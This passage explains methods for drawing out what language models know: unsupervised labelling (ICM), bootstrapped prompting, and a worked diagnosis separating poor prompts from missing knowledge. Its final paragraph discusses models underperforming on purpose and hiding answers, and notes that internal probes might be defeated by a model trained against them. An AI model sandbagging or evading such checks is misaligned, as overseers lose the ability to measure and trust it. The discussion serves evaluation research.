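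The search can correct earlier labels. Wen and colleagues then used the finished labels in a long few-shot prompt or for fine-tuning. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models fine-tuned on labels from three sources. The first column uses correct labels, except on Alpaca, where the labels come from crowdworkers.

| Task | Correct or human labels | Labels by GPT-4o | Labels by ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
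| Judging GSM8K solutions | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Judging TruthfulQA answers | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the better of two replies (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Choosing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

On the first three tasks, zero-shot prompts often did no better than guessing, even though Wen and colleagues used a prompt that Anthropic had carefully optimised for base models. ICM also far outperformed zero-shot prompting of chat models. In the blog task, people answered correctly about 60% of the time, so ICM elicited an ability that the model could not have learned from human labels.

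Because ICM adds no answers from outside, its gains are good evidence that zero-shot prompts had understated what the models could judge. When Wen and colleagues replaced ICM's labels with randomly corrupted ones of the same accuracy, few-shot prompts worked considerably worse. ICM's labels therefore helped because they reflected the model's own idea of the task, including its mistakes. The TruthfulQA result needs some caution, because a model could form a coherent set of labels partly from the style that true answers on that test share.

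ICM can find only a concept that already stands out to the model. When Wen and colleagues secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

### When another feature stands out more than truth

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tests what happens when a dataset contains a feature that is more salient to a model than truth. Instead of ICM, it uses bootstrapped few-shot prompting, which needs less compute and which earlier work had found to give labels of similar accuracy. The model labels some examples, and the evaluator puts them into a prompt for labelling the next batch. After several rounds, the evaluator puts the latest labels into the final prompt. The paper also tests classifiers trained without labels and classifiers trained on an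 easy task with known answers.

The models had to pick the correct one of two solutions to each GSM8K problem. When the prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

Naming the intended property in the prompt did not always make a method follow it. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method still sorted them by political leaning. When the prompt asked about sexual explicitness in comments from news sites, most methods followed toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely. Bootstrapped prompts were the exception on the comments, but they failed on the political statements.

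The methods also gave confident answers to questions with no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematical solutions with political opinions that a liberal or conservative might hold. Some methods separated right from wrong solutions quite well, but they assigned roughly as much confidence to the opinions as to the mathematics.

These failures are serious for open research questions. Most specialists' view may be more salient to a model than the truth, and a label-free method could then produce coherent answers that repeat that view. Without an answer key, nobody would notice the error. ICM and bootstrapped prompts are useful for finding knowledge that other prompts missed, but only labelled questions can confirm that they found it.

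### From questions with answers to questions without

Locked models offer some hope that a prompt chosen on questions we can grade will also work on questions we can't, since demonstrations at one level of difficulty unlocked mathematics at all levels. But this evidence is limited, because the skill was the same at every level and a single change in training had hidden it.

Canavan and colleagues' results are less consistent. They trained a classifier on simple comparisons of numbers and used it to detect malicious sequences of computer commands. It scored a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one 87% of the time with Llama 3.1 70B and 67% of the time with the 8-billion-parameter version. Guessing would achieve 50%.

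Before assuming that a prompt's advantage carries over to unsolved problems, an evaluator can check whether it holds as questions get harder. Suppose one prompt beats another by 9 points on undergraduate questions, 6 on graduate questions and 1 on the hardest questions that specialists can grade. The lead has almost disappeared, so there is little reason to prefer that prompt on unsolved problems. If the lead stays at 8 or 9 points at all three levels, using the better prompt is reasonable, although its score on those problems remains unknown. The evaluator can also record the model's answers to questions that an experiment will soon settle, and grade them when the results arrive.

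### A diagnosis on 200 questions

Suppose an evaluator has 200 expert-level questions with short written answers supplied by specialists. The evaluator splits the questions in half, tests everything chosen or trained on one half against the other, and then swaps the halves, so that each score on unseen questions covers all 200.

The evaluator takes five measurements:

- The first is accuracy with one plain prompt.
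- The second is the score of the best of 50 varied prompts on the questions used to choose it.
- The third is the score of the same prompt on fresh questions, which estimates the prompted ceiling.
- The fourth is accuracy on fresh questions after fine-tuning on the other half.
- The fifth comes from a classifier that reads the model's activations and picks the right answer from ten candidates. If it is right 44% of the time, correcting for guessing gives (0.44 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 38%.

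The table shows what four invented models might score. All of them get 12% with the plain prompt.

| Diagnosis | Plain prompt | Best prompt, search questions | Best prompt, fresh questions | Fine-tuned | Internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | 12% | 17% | 13% | 14% | 16% |
| Poor prompt | 12% | 39% | 36% | 38% | 40% |
| Knowledge that prompts cannot reach | 12% | 18% | 14% | 35% | 38% |
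| Overfitted search | 12% | 31% | 13% | 14% | 16% |

A poor prompt is the easiest problem to diagnose. The searched prompt triples the score on fresh questions, and neither fine-tuning nor the classifier gives a much higher score. The evaluator can report 36% as the prompted ceiling, with a standard error of about 3 points.

The overfitted search looks almost as good until the evaluator tries its prompt on fresh questions and the score drops 18 points. Luck alone could raise the best of 50 equally good prompts by at most about 8 points on 100 questions, so the prompt probably contains hints about the search questions. Since the other scores are also low, this model seems to lack the knowledge too. But a model could know a great deal even if its prompt search overfitted, so the evaluator should still compare the remaining columns.

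In the third case, the search seems to have finished, but light training raises the score from 14% to 35%. To check the difference, the evaluator counts the questions that changed. If fine-tuning corrected b answers and spoiled c, the standard error of the change in accuracy over N questions is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / N) / N

Training corrected 48 answers and spoiled 6, a gain of 21 points with a standard error of 3.4, so the gain is very unlikely to be chance. The evaluator then repeats the training with shuffled answers. If that alone raises the score to 20%, only about 15 of the 21 points are likely to reflect knowledge. The evaluator can also train on ten examples instead of a hundred. If most of the gain remains, the training probably drew out knowledge the model already had. The evaluator should also try new kinds of prompt, because "cannot reach" means only that these 50 prompts failed.

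Missing knowledge is the hardest diagnosis to establish because it depends on every method failing to find the knowledge. If fine-tuning corrects 9 answers and spoils 7, the gain is 1 point, with a 95% interval from about −3 to +5, so the model may know a few more answers that training could draw out. A better classifier might also find knowledge that a simple one misses. The evaluator can conclude that none of the methods found much more knowledge, but not that the model lacks it.

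Real results will often be mixed. If the plain prompt scores 12%, the best prompt 25% on fresh questions and the fine-tuned model 35%, then about 13 points come from a better prompt and 10 from training. If only the internal score is high, the model may recognise answers it can't produce, or the classifier may be using a clue in the candidates. Replacing the wrong candidates with right answers to other questions helps distinguish these two explanations.

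A model might also do badly on purpose. Its scores could look like the third case in the table, which can't distinguish deliberate failure from other causes. Dingeto found that recognition stayed high in models trained to hide answers, but fell to about the level of unknown questions after training meant to remove the knowledge. Internal readings are therefore useful for detecting hidden knowledge, though a model trained specifically to defeat them could succeed. Greenblatt and colleagues did not test models designed to resist fine-tuning. Natural recall failures tend to involve obscure facts in many subjects, so a large gap confined to one sensitive subject would be a reason to investigate further.
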